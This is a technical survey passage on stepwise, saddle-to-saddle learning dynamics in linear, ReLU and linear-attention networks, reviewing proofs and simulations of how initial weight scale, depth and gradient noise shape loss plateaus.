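The exact solutions hold only for starting weights that already point along the modes of the data. In practice, networks don't start with such weights, because the modes have to be found through training. Simulations with random starting weights gave similar curves, and from 2019 onwards several groups tried to prove that they must. For two-layer networks, a proof now covers the full sequence of steps, under conditions that still exclude most real data. For deeper networks with ordinary weight matrices, the proof covers only the first step.

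### Finite steps and correlated inputs

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, kept the aligned start and relaxed other conditions. They wrote the starting size of the weights as e^(−δ) and let δ grow. With two weight matrices, a mode of strength *s* appears after a wait of about δ/*s*, which goes to infinity, while its rise takes a fixed time. They therefore measured time in units of δ, so that the waits stay finite and the rise times shrink to zero. In this limit, each mode's curve becomes a step that is zero until time 1/*s* and complete immediately after.

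Between the *k*-th step and the next, the network makes the best predictions possible for a matrix of rank *k*, meaning one that expresses *k* independent modes. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. They normally impose the rank limit explicitly, but here it results from stopping training early.

Gidel and his co-authors also proved the result for gradient descent with finite steps. The usual estimates of how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow hold only over a fixed length of time, but the time to be covered here grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. Their proof requires steps that are small compared with the gaps between neighbouring strengths. For two modes of strength 1 and 0.9, it covers step sizes up to about 0.06.

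The inputs no longer have to be whitened, but the directions in which they vary must nearly match the input patterns of the modes. Gidel and colleagues measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.03 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 0.17 for a shrunken version of the larger ImageNet. The inputs' distance from being whitened was about 0.7 for all three, so the new assumption is much closer to holding. But the theorem requires the mismatch to vanish far faster than the starting weights in the limit. For a starting size of 10⁻⁶, the formula, taken literally, gives a mismatch of about 10⁻²¹⁸. The measurements therefore make steps plausible on real images but don't prove that they occur.

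### How small the starting weights must be

Taking the limit of vanishing initial weights doesn't establish how small those weights must be. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that the required size depends on the number of layers. A depth-2 model learns its components one at a time only if its initial weights are exponentially small, while polynomially small weights are enough for deeper models.

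The difference follows from the formulas for a single mode. Suppose two modes have strengths near *s* that differ by a small fraction *r*, and both start at strength ε. With two matrices, the wait is about ln(1/ε)/(2*s*), so the two waits differ by about *r* times that. This gap has to exceed the duration of a rise, which is roughly 2/*s*, so ln(1/ε) must be larger than a constant divided by *r*. That means ε has to be exponentially small in 1/*r*. With three matrices, the wait is about ε^(−1/3)/*s*, and ε only needs to be smaller than a constant times *r*³.

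For modes that differ by 10 per cent, three matrices need a start of only about 10⁻⁴, compared with the earlier 10⁻²¹ for two. For modes that differ by only 1 per cent, two matrices need about 10⁻¹⁹² and three need about 10⁻⁷. Once squared errors enter the sum, no computer could store 10⁻¹⁹² as an ordinary number with useful precision, but 10⁻⁷ poses no such problem. Distinct steps are therefore more credible in deep networks than in the two-layer network that most of the proofs concern. The drawback is again a longer wait: with three matrices and a start of 10⁻⁷, a mode of strength 1 needs more than 200 units of time. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* shows examples of one-at-a-time learning in a depth-4 network that recovers a matrix from partial measurements and in a depth-3 diagonal network, a simpler model described below.

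### Three regimes

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, dropped the aligned start. They used a network with L weight matrices and *w* neurons in every hidden layer, and drew each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance w^(−γ), so a larger γ gives smaller weights. They then studied how the distances from this random start to the nearest global minimum and to the nearest saddle change as the network gets wider.

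If γ is below 1, then as the width w grows, the distance to the nearest minimum shrinks as w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2) and the distance to the nearest saddle grows as w^((1−γ)/2). If γ is above 1, the distance to the minimum stays of order 1 and the distance to the saddle shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2). At γ = 1, both distances are of order 1. The table lists these distances for four matrices and a width of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, which the theorem does not give.

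| γ | Typical starting weight | Distance to nearest minimum | Distance to nearest saddle | Plateaus as the network widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.2 | disappear |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | keep their length |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | grow longer |

The distance to a saddle depends on the first and last matrices. Setting both to zero makes the gradient vanish, and together they hold a number of weights proportional to *w*, each with variance w^(−γ). The distance to a minimum in the top row is short because a wide network has so many weights that tiny changes to all of them add up to any change in the output that the task requires.

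Values of γ below 1 form the lazy regime, where the internal features barely change and the output follows the same path as in a network with one weight matrix, apart from a change of learning rate. There are no plateaus and no preference for low-rank solutions. The range stops at γ = 1 − 1/L because larger weights would make the initial output blow up as the width grows. Values above 1 form the saddle-to-saddle regime. At γ = 1, the network still passes near a saddle at the start of training, but widening the network does not lengthen the plateau. This case corresponds to the "maximal update" scaling, which others designed to keep features changing in very wide networks.

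The size of the weights does not settle the regime by itself. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer networks exactly for a whole family of starts that runs from feature learning to the lazy regime. They assumed whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Their family has one parameter, λ, which measures how much larger the weights of one layer are than those of the other, and which stays constant during training. For an aligned mode whose two weights multiply to *u*, these assumptions give

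τ du/dt = √(4u² + λ²) (s − u).

When λ = 0, this reduces to the earlier equation, and *u* follows an S-shaped curve. When λ is large, the square root is almost constant, and *u* rises fastest at the start, at a rate that no longer depends on the strength of the mode. Unequal layers can therefore remove the plateaus from a network's training. If *u* starts at zero, *s* = 1 and τ = 1, the mode reaches half height at time 0.33 for λ = 2 and at time 3.0 for λ = 0.01.

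The same parameter determines what happens when a trained network has to learn the opposite of what it knows. If the two-weight chain starts at *a* = *b* = 1 and the target changes from 1 to −1, the weights stay equal and shrink to the saddle at the origin, where they remain. If *a* and *b* differ in size, a² − b² stays constant and nonzero, so the chain cannot reach the origin and learns the new target. Dominé and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two-layer networks. In their simulations with λ = 0, rounding errors eventually let the network escape, but only after a very long delay. A network can therefore reach a saddle partway through training even if its initial weights were not small.

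### Leaving the origin as a network of width 1

To study the saddle-to-saddle regime, Jacot and colleagues fixed the width, multiplied one random set of starting weights by a factor α, and let α go to zero. The starting point then approaches the saddle at the origin, where all weights are zero. The weights at any fixed time also tend to zero, so they had to analyze the weights at an escape time that grows as α shrinks. This time is of order ln(1/α) for a network with two weight matrices and α^(−(L−2)) for one with L > 2 matrices.

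They proved that the weights leave the origin along a path that a network of width 1 would follow. Such a network has one neuron in each hidden layer and can express only one mode. In the wide network, every hidden layer carries one signal, spread over its neurons in fixed proportions that depend on the random initial weights. The path is otherwise the same for every start.

This happens because stronger modes grow faster. With two matrices, if two modes have strengths 2 and 1 and their weights start at 10⁻⁶, the weaker mode's weights have reached only 10⁻³ when the stronger mode's reach 1. The difference in growth is greater with three matrices. In the approximation that holds near the origin, a weight *a* obeys da/dt = s a². From a start of 0.01, the stronger mode's weights shoot up at about time 50, when the weaker mode's have only doubled to 0.02. By the time the output visibly changes,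 one mode is already much larger than the others.

The theorem assumes that one mode is strictly stronger than all the others, which is true for almost all data. It covers any differentiable convex measure of error and does not require whitened inputs. For networks with two or three matrices, it holds with probability 1 over the random starting weights. For networks with four or more, the proof gives a probability of at least 1/2. The saddle at the origin is so flat in these deeper networks that Jacot and his co-authors could not rule out training getting stuck at it or at another saddle connected to it. They conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

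Li, Luo and Lyu had described much the same process in 2020 under the name greedy low-rank learning. Jacot and colleagues consider the two results nearly equivalent for two matrices. Li and his co-authors followed the product of the matrices instead of the weights, which avoids the arbitrary proportions in the hidden layers. For deeper networks, their method needs layers that start exactly balanced, which random weights are not. Like Jacot and colleagues, they proved only the first step.

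### One rank at a time

Once the wide network follows a width-1 path, it approaches the point where a width-1 network would stop improving. Unless this point already solves the task, it is a saddle of the wide network, because the remaining neurons are idle and using them would lower the loss. This saddle is the linear counterpart of Fukumizu and Amari's small network inside a large one. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the process then repeats, with the weights leaving this second saddle as a width-2 network would, approaching a saddle of rank 2, and so on until they reach a minimum.

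If the conjecture is true, gradient descent from tiny weights fits a network of width 1 until the loss stops falling, adds a neuron, fits the network of width 2, and continues until the task is solved. Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy because each round makes the best available improvement without looking ahead. The result tends to have low rank even without an explicit penalty on rank.

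This remains a conjecture because of two obstacles. The first is that the random start guarantees that the weights leave the origin in a typical direction, but there is no such guarantee at the second saddle. The first stage determines the path the weights take to that saddle, and they could arrive along one of the rare directions that do not lead out the usual way. Adding a little random noise to the weights near each saddle would solve this problem, but it would change the algorithm. The second obstacle arises in deep networks. Every direction is equally flat at the origin, but at the next saddle the loss curves upwards along the mode already learned and is flat along the others, so the tools that worked at the origin do not carry over directly.

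The evidence for the full sequence is experimental. Jacot and his co-authors trained a network with four matrices, width 100 and γ = 2 to reproduce a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss went through three plateaus, which correspond to the origin, a saddle of rank 1 and a saddle of rank 2. They also ran the greedy algorithm separately and plotted its three successive paths next to the path of the weights. Nothing in the run contradicts the general claim, but one matrix is weak evidence for it.

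A further experiment shows why low rank matters. Networks had to fill in a 30 by 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. In the lazy regime, they fitted the visible entries with matrices of almost full rank and did no better on the hidden ones than a network that always outputs zero. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, they trained slowly but generalised, with an error close to zero on the hidden entries. Training time in this regime grows without bound as the network widens.

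### Diagonal networks, where the whole sequence has a proof

In a diagonal linear network, each input passes through its own chain of weights, and the network sums the results. The network is therefore a linear regression model in which the coefficient β of each input is the product of the weights in its chain. Berthier, and then Pesme and Flammarion, proved in 2023 that two-layer networks of this kind go through a complete sequence of saddles during training, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero.

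For positive coefficients with two equal weights per chain, the mechanism takes one line:

dβ/dt = 2gβ,

where *g* is the correlation between that input and the remaining error. The logarithm of β therefore climbs at rate 2*g*. All coefficients start at a tiny value ε and have to climb a height of ln(1/ε) before they affect the output. The first to arrive becomes active, and the network quickly settles at the best fit that uses the active inputs alone. This changes the error, and with it the rate at which every other coefficient climbs. In the whitened networks of Saxe and colleagues the modes ran side by side without touching. Here what the network has learned affects when it learns the next thing.

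The network can also unlearn an input it has already learned. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent inputs, A and B, each with variance 1. A third input, C, also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. C has a covariance of 1.2 with the target, while A and B each have a covariance of 1.

| Time, in units of ln(1/ε) | Active inputs | Coefficients of A, B, C | Loss |
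|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.42 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.42 to 0.71 | C | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.28 |
| after 0.71 | A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The network learns the stand-in, C, first. By then A and B have climbed five-sixths of the way to becoming active, but C already explains most of what they would explain, so their rate of climb drops from 2 to 0.56. They become active at time 0.71 instead of 0.50. The best fit then excludes C, and its coefficient falls back to zero.

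Learned coordinates can return to zero, and the number of active ones need not rise by one at each step. Berthier's proof rules out such reversals by assuming that no two inputs are positively correlated, but Pesme and Flammarion's proof allows them. When many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, the sequence ends at the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually has few non-zero coefficients.

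The example is relevant to any ability that might replace cruder methods. A shortcut that works fairly well delays the better solution by removing much of the error that would have driven the network to learn it. But diagonal networks are still linear regressions, and the inputs fix their coordinates in advance, so the example doesn't prove that the same delay occurs for features that a network has to learn.

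### Gradient noise

Real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In 1989 Baldi and Hornik expected the resulting noise to keep networks from getting stuck at saddles. If noise immediately pushed the weights away from every saddle, the plateaus that the theory predicts would not appear in real training.

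Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled SGD as gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on the weights. For whitened inputs and aligned, balanced layers, each mode follows a separate random equation. The variance of the noise along a mode of strength *s* that has grown to *u* is proportional to

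(η/b) L² [2(s − u)² + σ²] u^(4−4/L),

where η is the learning rate, *b* the batch size and σ² the variance of random errors in the labels. The last factor matters most. Near a saddle *u* is tiny, and the typical size of the noise shrinks with the same power of *u* as the gradient itself. The reason is that the gradient for one layer contains the weights of all the other layers as factors, whether one computes it from a single example or from all of them. The noise is weakest where Baldi and Hornik needed it.

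Without label errors, the noise along a mode peaks when the mode is half learned in a two-matrix network, or 60 per cent learned in a four-matrix one, and disappears as the mode reaches full strength. In principle, one could use this peak to detect a step in progress, but not to predict one during the plateau.

In experiments with six matrices and five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as ordinary gradient descent, but more slowly. The order held even though the layers were neither exactly aligned nor balanced. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the random equations used to model it needed about 30. The model is therefore good evidence that noise preserves the order, but it predicts the length of each plateau poorly.

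Corlouer and colleagues also review work by Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that gradient noise pulls weights towards settings in which neurons vanish or duplicate one another. These settings cause the plateaus described by Saad and Solla and by Fukumizu and Amari, so noise might even prolong plateaus in nonlinear networks.

### Random directions and a crowd of modes

In October 2026 Martin and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks with whitened inputs, the full sequence follows from an initialization that does not depend on the data. They credit the staircase itself to earlier work. One layer starts at zero, and the other consists of random perpendicular vectors of length √(2ρ), where ρ sets the initialization scale. Varre and colleagues published a closely related result in 2023, but their network was wide enough for its directions to stay frozen. In the 2026 theorem the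 hidden layer is narrower than the input, so its directions have to turn towards the modes before the network can learn them.

The network reaches Saxe's aligned weights on its own during the first plateau in the loss. The strongest *k* directions in its output converge to the strongest *k* modes of the data, and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where *g* is now the gap in strength between mode *k* and the next. With strengths of 2 and 1 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, the first mode becomes visible at about time 3.5, and by then this factor has fallen to a thousandth.

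The network learns the modes over a longer timescale. At time *t* = *x* ln(1/ρ), it has fully learned every mode stronger than 1/(2*x*) and none of the weaker ones, as long as it has enough hidden units. This holds with probability 1 in the limit of small ρ, and each intermediate state is a saddle. This proves the conjecture of Jacot and his co-authors for two layers and whitened inputs, at least for starting weights of this kind.

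In the very large networks mentioned earlier, whose modes fill a continuous range of strengths, the steps merge, leaving only the first plateau. The rule about 1/(2*x*) still applies and gives the shape of the descent. If the strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2, for example, the loss stays flat until time 0.25 ln(1/ρ), has fallen halfway by 0.30 ln(1/ρ), and reaches the bottom at 0.50 ln(1/ρ).

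The descent in this example also takes as long as the plateau before it, however small the starting weights are. Smaller weights therefore lengthen both, whereas for a single mode they lengthen only the plateau. To show the limit, Martin and his co-authors ran simulations with 500 inputs and ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far below anything used in practice. At ordinary scales the steps are even less distinct.

A network of this kind therefore shows a separate step only when a mode is clearly stronger than everything learned after it or clearly weaker than everything learned before it. If a reasoning core behaved like one mode among many of similar strength, its arrival would not be visible in the total loss, even if the core formed quickly. Depth might restore the steps, but the closed formula behind the theorem exists only for two layers and whitened inputs. For deeper networks, earlier simulations with a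 single output suggest that the directions still align before the mode grows, though no longer on a clearly separate timescale, and nobody has proved how the two processes interact.

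## Nonlinear networks and attention, 2021 to 2026

The proofs of step-by-step learning described so far concern linear networks, but nonlinear networks show plateaus too. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) cites stepwise loss curves from convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images with the attention mechanism that language models use. Nobody can solve the training equations of such networks in general, so theorists have looked for features of the loss landscape that different architectures share.

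Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) give the most general account. They prove that a wide network contains the critical points of narrower networks of the same type, and that these points are connected by invariant manifolds on which the wide network acts like a narrow one. They argue that in some architectures, small initial weights cause training to pass close to these manifolds. The critical points and manifolds exist at any depth, but whether plateaus occur depends on training approaching the manifolds, and the evidence for that comes from simulations and an analysis of two-layer networks near their saddles.

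### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The analysis treats a layer as a sum over its units. Each unit has incoming weights *u* and outgoing weights *v*, and the layer computes

ϕ(z; u₁)v₁ + ϕ(z; u₂)v₂ + …,

where *z* is the layer's input and ϕ is the response of a unit. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a hidden neuron. In a convolutional layer it is a kernel, a small pattern of weights that the network slides across an image. In an attention layer it is an attention head, which compares each position in a sequence with the others and passes on a weighted average of what the matching positions contain. Its query and key weights do the comparing and make up *u*. Its value weights transform the result and make up *v*.

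Fukumizu and Amari had shown that copying a hidden neuron, or adding an idle one, turns a critical point of a small network into a critical point of a larger one. Copying works for every ϕ, so it also works for kernels and attention heads. Adding an idle unit works whenever some setting of *u* makes the unit's response zero for every input.

Zhang and colleagues add two constructions for particular kinds of unit. The first is for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common type of hidden neuron that passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its response, so two neurons can together compute the same function as one if their incoming weights point in the same direction, even when they differ in length. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 can be replaced by two neurons, one with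 weights 2 and 1.5 and the other with weights 1 and 3. The second construction is for linear units, where the new neuron's weights can be any of a large family of combinations of the existing ones, as long as the existing outgoing weights change to compensate.

The extra constructions are needed to describe training. In simulations that start from small weights, the network pauses near saddles with idle, proportional or linearly dependent units, and none of these saddles is a kind that only copying can produce.

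If a wider network can reach a lower loss than a narrow one, the narrow network's best solution is a saddle or a local minimum of the wider network's loss. It is always a saddle in deep linear networks, and it is a saddle in other architectures under mild conditions.

### When a wide network acts like a narrow one

Gradient flow preserves certain relations between units. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, so its weights stay zero. ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear layer, units with linearly dependent weights stay dependent. Each relation defines an invariant manifold. On this manifold, the network acts as if it were one unit narrower, because one could delete a unit and adjust the others without changing the function. If several relations hold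 at once, the effective width is reduced further.

The remaining units are the effective units, which each add something the others do not already compute. Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of effective units, so one function is simpler than another if the architecture can express it with fewer units. Which functions count as simple depends on the type of layer.

| Layer | One effective unit is | What increases during training |
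|---|---|---|
| Linear | one independent direction in the weights, usually spread over many neurons | rank |
| ReLU | a group of neurons whose weights point the same way | number of kinks, where the function bends |
| Convolutional | a kernel, or a group of kernels that duplicate one another | number of distinct kernels |
| Linear attention | a head with sizeable weights | number of active heads |

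A solution that is simple in this sense is not necessarily useful. For example, convolutional networks often classify objects by texture, although a shape-based classifier could generalise better.

The manifolds provide a route from one saddle to the next. When a network is at a saddle with one effective unit, giving one of its idle units small nonzero weights breaks exactly one relation and puts the network on a manifold with two effective units. Gradient flow then moves the network along this manifold until it reaches a critical point of the two-unit network. If two units cannot solve the task, that point is usually another saddle, and the process can repeat.

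Such routes exist, but a random initialization never lies exactly on one, and a random disturbance near a saddle breaks all the relations at once. Training can follow such a route only approximately, and only if one unit, or one direction in the weights, grows much faster than the rest.

### A lead from the data or a lead from the start

In linear layers, the lead comes from the data, because the weights grow faster along stronger modes. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time the strongest mode's weights reach a size of about 1, those of the next mode have reached about

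ε^(1 − s₂/s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a second mode nine-tenths as strong, this is 0.25, and the two are hardly separate. Every hidden neuron takes part in this growth, and all of them turn towards the same direction. The weight matrix then has rank 1, although no neuron is idle.

In linear attention, the lead comes from the starting weights. (Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns a head's comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.) The response of such a head contains the product of its key and query weights, so it is quadratic in *u*. The same is true of quadratic networks, whose neurons square their input. The simplest equation with this kind of growth is

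dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a second unit that started at 0.009 is only at 0.083. The first unit's lead grows from about 10 per cent to twelvefold because a larger unit has a higher proportional growth rate. If both units start ten times smaller, the second is only at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Under the exponential rule dv/dt = v, the second unit would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

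Zhang and colleagues derive a corresponding result near the origin for the full equations, in which each unit has a vector of incoming weights. When one unit's weights reach a size of about 1, the other units' weights are still of order ε. The result assumes that the matrix linking the data to the targets is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Unlike the result for the linear case, it does not require a gap between the strengths of different patterns. One head grows while the others stay close to zero, so the weights end up sparse, whereas in a linear layer they have low rank.

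The data determine the order of learning in a linear network, but in linear attention the random starting weights determine which head grows first and influence when. In the simple equation, raising the largest starting weight from 0.010 to 0.012 moves the arrival from time 99 to time 82. Two runs on the same data with different starting weights can therefore improve at noticeably different times.

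Linear attention resembles a linear network with three weight matrices. Both multiply three sets of small weights, and in both the weights grow at a rate proportional to their square. However, all the units in the second hidden layer of the three-matrix network share the first matrix, while each attention head has its own key, query and value weights. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the important factor is how the response depends on the weights that belong to a single unit. In the deep linear network that dependence is linear, so they expect the data to determine what grows first. Their simulations and earlier studies are consistent with this.

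### Heads, widths and starting weights

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulated networks with three patterns to learn. Adding hidden neurons to a linear network that already has enough of them should change little, because all its neurons grow in the same direction. Adding heads to linear attention should shorten the plateaus, because the largest random starting weights are closer together when there are more of them. In the simple equation, a unit that starts at 0.010 arrives 11 time units before one that starts at 0.009, but only 1 time unit before one that starts at 0.0099.

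In another test, the three patterns were equally strong. The linear network kept its first plateau and then learned all three patterns together. Linear attention still learned in steps, but with shorter plateaus. This explained why earlier work on linear attention had found plateaus even when the eigenvalues thought to set their length were equal.

One test used large starting weights of low rank with a small random disturbance added. A linear network with such weights starts far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. Its loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, then levelled off and went through further plateaus and S-shaped drops. As far as the authors know, nobody had observed this before. The exact solutions for deep linear networks assume that the network has learned nothing yet, and they left open whether a network with some prior learning would also learn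 in steps. A partly trained network may resemble this large, structured start more than tiny random weights, so the result makes late plateaus more plausible, at least in linear networks.

When the rank of the large starting weights matched the rank the task required, the loss fell rapidly without a plateau. The network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. A smooth exponential loss curve therefore does not prove that a network is in the lazy regime.

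With ordinary random initial weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were shorter and less distinct, as in the exact solutions, but the networks still learned solutions in roughly increasing order of complexity.

The same researchers also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one more singular value in the first weight matrix, and the second plateau was longer for pairs that are harder to distinguish. The singular value that governs the second plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the second pattern grows just over a third as fast for the harder pair. The starting weights had a typical size of 10⁻⁶, much smaller than the few hundredths that standard methods would use for a layer with 784 inputs.

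### Networks that the mechanism does not cover

On this account, saddle-to-saddle dynamics has two requirements. The network must start close to an invariant manifold with too few effective units for the task, and it must stay close to a slightly wider manifold as it escapes each saddle. Large random weights fail the first requirement because they are almost surely far from every such manifold. Some networks fail it because a single unit can already solve the task. For example, a linear network with one output must leave the saddle at the origin but meets no others after that.

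Networks with tanh neurons do not meet the second requirement. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so the weights first grow along one direction, as in a linear network. But doubling the input of a tanh neuron does not double its output, so neurons with proportional weights compute different functions. Gradient flow therefore does not keep their weights proportional, and does not lead the network to a saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general, even though their early training resembles the start of such dynamics. Earlier simulations had shown stepwise learning in a tanh network, but on a task that a linear network could also solve.

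A more serious gap is softmax attention, which most language models use. A softmax head with zero query and key weights averages all positions equally, and no setting of those weights makes its output zero for every input, so the construction with idle units does not apply. The constructions for proportional and linearly dependent units do not apply either. That leaves only exact copies, the kind of critical point that training did not visit in the simulations. Zhang and colleagues simulated a softmax model but did not analyze its path, so their account of attention covers only linear attention.

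### ReLU networks

The idea that ReLU neurons form groups that act as one is older than the general framework. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs* that this grouping produces a full saddle-to-saddle sequence in the special case of a two-layer network with a single output, small starting weights and mutually perpendicular training inputs.

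At first the neurons change direction without growing much. Those with positive outgoing weights turn towards a common direction determined by the examples with positive targets, and those with negative outgoing weights turn towards one determined by the examples with negative targets. One group then grows and fits its examples while the other is still tiny. The network pauses near a saddle, then the second group grows and the loss goes to zero. The final network is equivalent to one with only two neurons, however many it started with.

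This proof covers the whole of training for a nonlinear network, but perpendicular inputs make the task easy, since a linear network could also fit any targets on them. With other inputs, early alignment can prevent training from reaching the global minimum. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies of two-layer ReLU networks in which the neurons gather around a few misleading directions when the task requires many. Groups of neurons that should split may then fail to do so, and what looks like a temporary plateau can be permanent.

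### Training as a greedy search

Jacot and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent in linear networks works like an algorithm that fits a narrow network, adds a unit and fits again. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a method of calculation for two-layer networks, called *Alternating Gradient Flows*. The method divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. The dormant neurons slowly turn towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. When one grows large enough, it becomes active, and all the active neurons then quickly settle at their best joint fit. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start to turn again.

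The algorithm predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. Kunin and colleagues proved that it agrees with gradient flow for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights shrink to zero, but for other networks the support comes mainly from simulations. Kunin and colleagues also applied it to quadratic networks trained on modular addition, where it predicts that the network learns wave patterns of different frequencies one after another, starting with those most prominent in the encoding of the numbers. The framework of Zhang and colleagues explains why gradient descent should behave like the algorithm.

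Ordinary training may resemble a greedy search. Neuron Pursuit, a training algorithm published in 2025, carries out such a search directly in deep networks. It adds neurons with carefully chosen weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Its success on a task would show that greedy growth can solve the task, but not that ordinary training works the same way.

### Attention and in-context learning

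In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues (2023) found that the rank of the difference between a transformer's current and starting weights rises during training. They proved this for small starting weights and diagonal weight matrices, a simplification that removes most of the interaction between coordinates. Their experiments suggest that the rank can also rise in this way without that simplification. Measuring the change in the weights can reveal incremental learning even in a network whose starting weights are too large to be near a saddle, so a rising rank does not by itself show that the network passed near any saddles.

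*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe, 2025) analyzes a simpler model in more detail. In-context learning means that a model uses earlier parts of its input to predict later parts better, without changing its weights. In the paper's task, each input sequence contains several pairs of numbers or vectors related by a linear rule, followed by a final item whose partner the model has to predict. The rule differs between sequences, so the model cannot store it in its weights and has to learn how to infer it from the examples.

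How the model learns this procedure depends on whether its attention heads have separate key and query weights. If each head merges them into a single matrix, the loss plateaus once and then drops sharply, because one head can express the whole solution. If the weights are separate and each head can handle only one direction of the input, the loss falls in a series of steps. At each step, the procedure takes into account one more of the inputs' principal components (the directions in which they vary most). Between steps, the model already performs in-context learning, but in a cruder form that ignores the remaining components.

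The example is closer to a reasoning core than anything in the linear theory, because the network learns a general procedure that it can apply to rules it has never seen. In one version the network learns the procedure in a single drop in the loss, and in the other it learns the procedure in usable parts. The task is the same in both, so knowing that a skill consists of one compact procedure would not be enough to predict how it will appear. The model is still a single layer without a softmax, whereas in-context learning in language models relies partly on induction heads, which work together with heads in earlier layers.

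### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

The rigorous results for deep nonlinear networks concern the first departure from the saddle at the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses this departure for ReLU networks with L weight matrices. Multiplying all the network's weights by a factor λ multiplies its output by λ^L. Near the origin, the loss is therefore a constant plus a term that also scales by λ^L.

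Because of this scaling, the direction of the weights can be analyzed separately from their overall size. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size. It settles at an escape direction, where the gradient points along the weights. The weights then grow while keeping their proportions. With two matrices, they grow exponentially. With more than two, they become infinite in finite time under the approximate equation, but in the real network their growth slows once the output is no longer small.

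The main theorem describes the fastest escape direction in a deep ReLU network. The later layers come close to rank 1 and the ReLU has almost no effect in them, but the first few layers can have higher rank. In a linear network, all layers have rank 1 during the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues give a small dataset for which the fastest escape direction has rank 2 in the first layer and rank 1 in the rest.

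The guarantee is weak at realistic depths. For layer ℓ, the theorem limits the share of the squared singular values that lie outside the largest one to at most

8c / (√ℓ − c),

where *c* depends on the data and the escape speed. If *c* is 1, this limit is no better than the trivial limit of 100 per cent for the first 81 layers, and it falls to 10 per cent only after about 6,500. The theorem establishes a trend with depth, and the actual singular values may be far more unequal than it guarantees. It also says nothing about which escape direction training finds. The weights settle at some escape direction, but it need not be the fastest.

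Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the later saddles of a deep ReLU network follow a similar pattern, with a different kind of rank, the "bottleneck rank", increasing by one at each step. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of dimensions to which the information in the middle of the network could be reduced without changing the output. A network of bottleneck rank 1 can transform its input in complicated ways, but it must reduce the result to a single number before producing its output.

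### How long the first plateau lasts

Rawal and DeWeese worked out the length of the first plateau for deep networks with a single output and smooth neurons such as tanh. They let the first *r* layers start at a small scale ε, while the other layers start at an ordinary scale. As ε shrinks, the time the network needs to escape from the origin is proportional to

1/Γ if r = 1,

ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,

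ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more.

Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target and averaging over the data.

The formulas have the same form as those for linear networks, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. With four small layers, for example, making their initial weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau a hundred times longer. The remaining layers change only the constant factor. A very deep network can therefore have a short first plateau if few of its layers start small.

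The proof extends a property of linear networks, in which the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant during training. With smooth nonlinear neurons, this difference changes only slightly. For a neuron with input z and response σ(z), the change depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which for tanh is about −2z³/3. At z = 0.1, that is less than 1 per cent of the neuron's response. The layers stay nearly balanced until the escape, which allows Rawal and DeWeese to reduce the whole network to the growth of a single signal.

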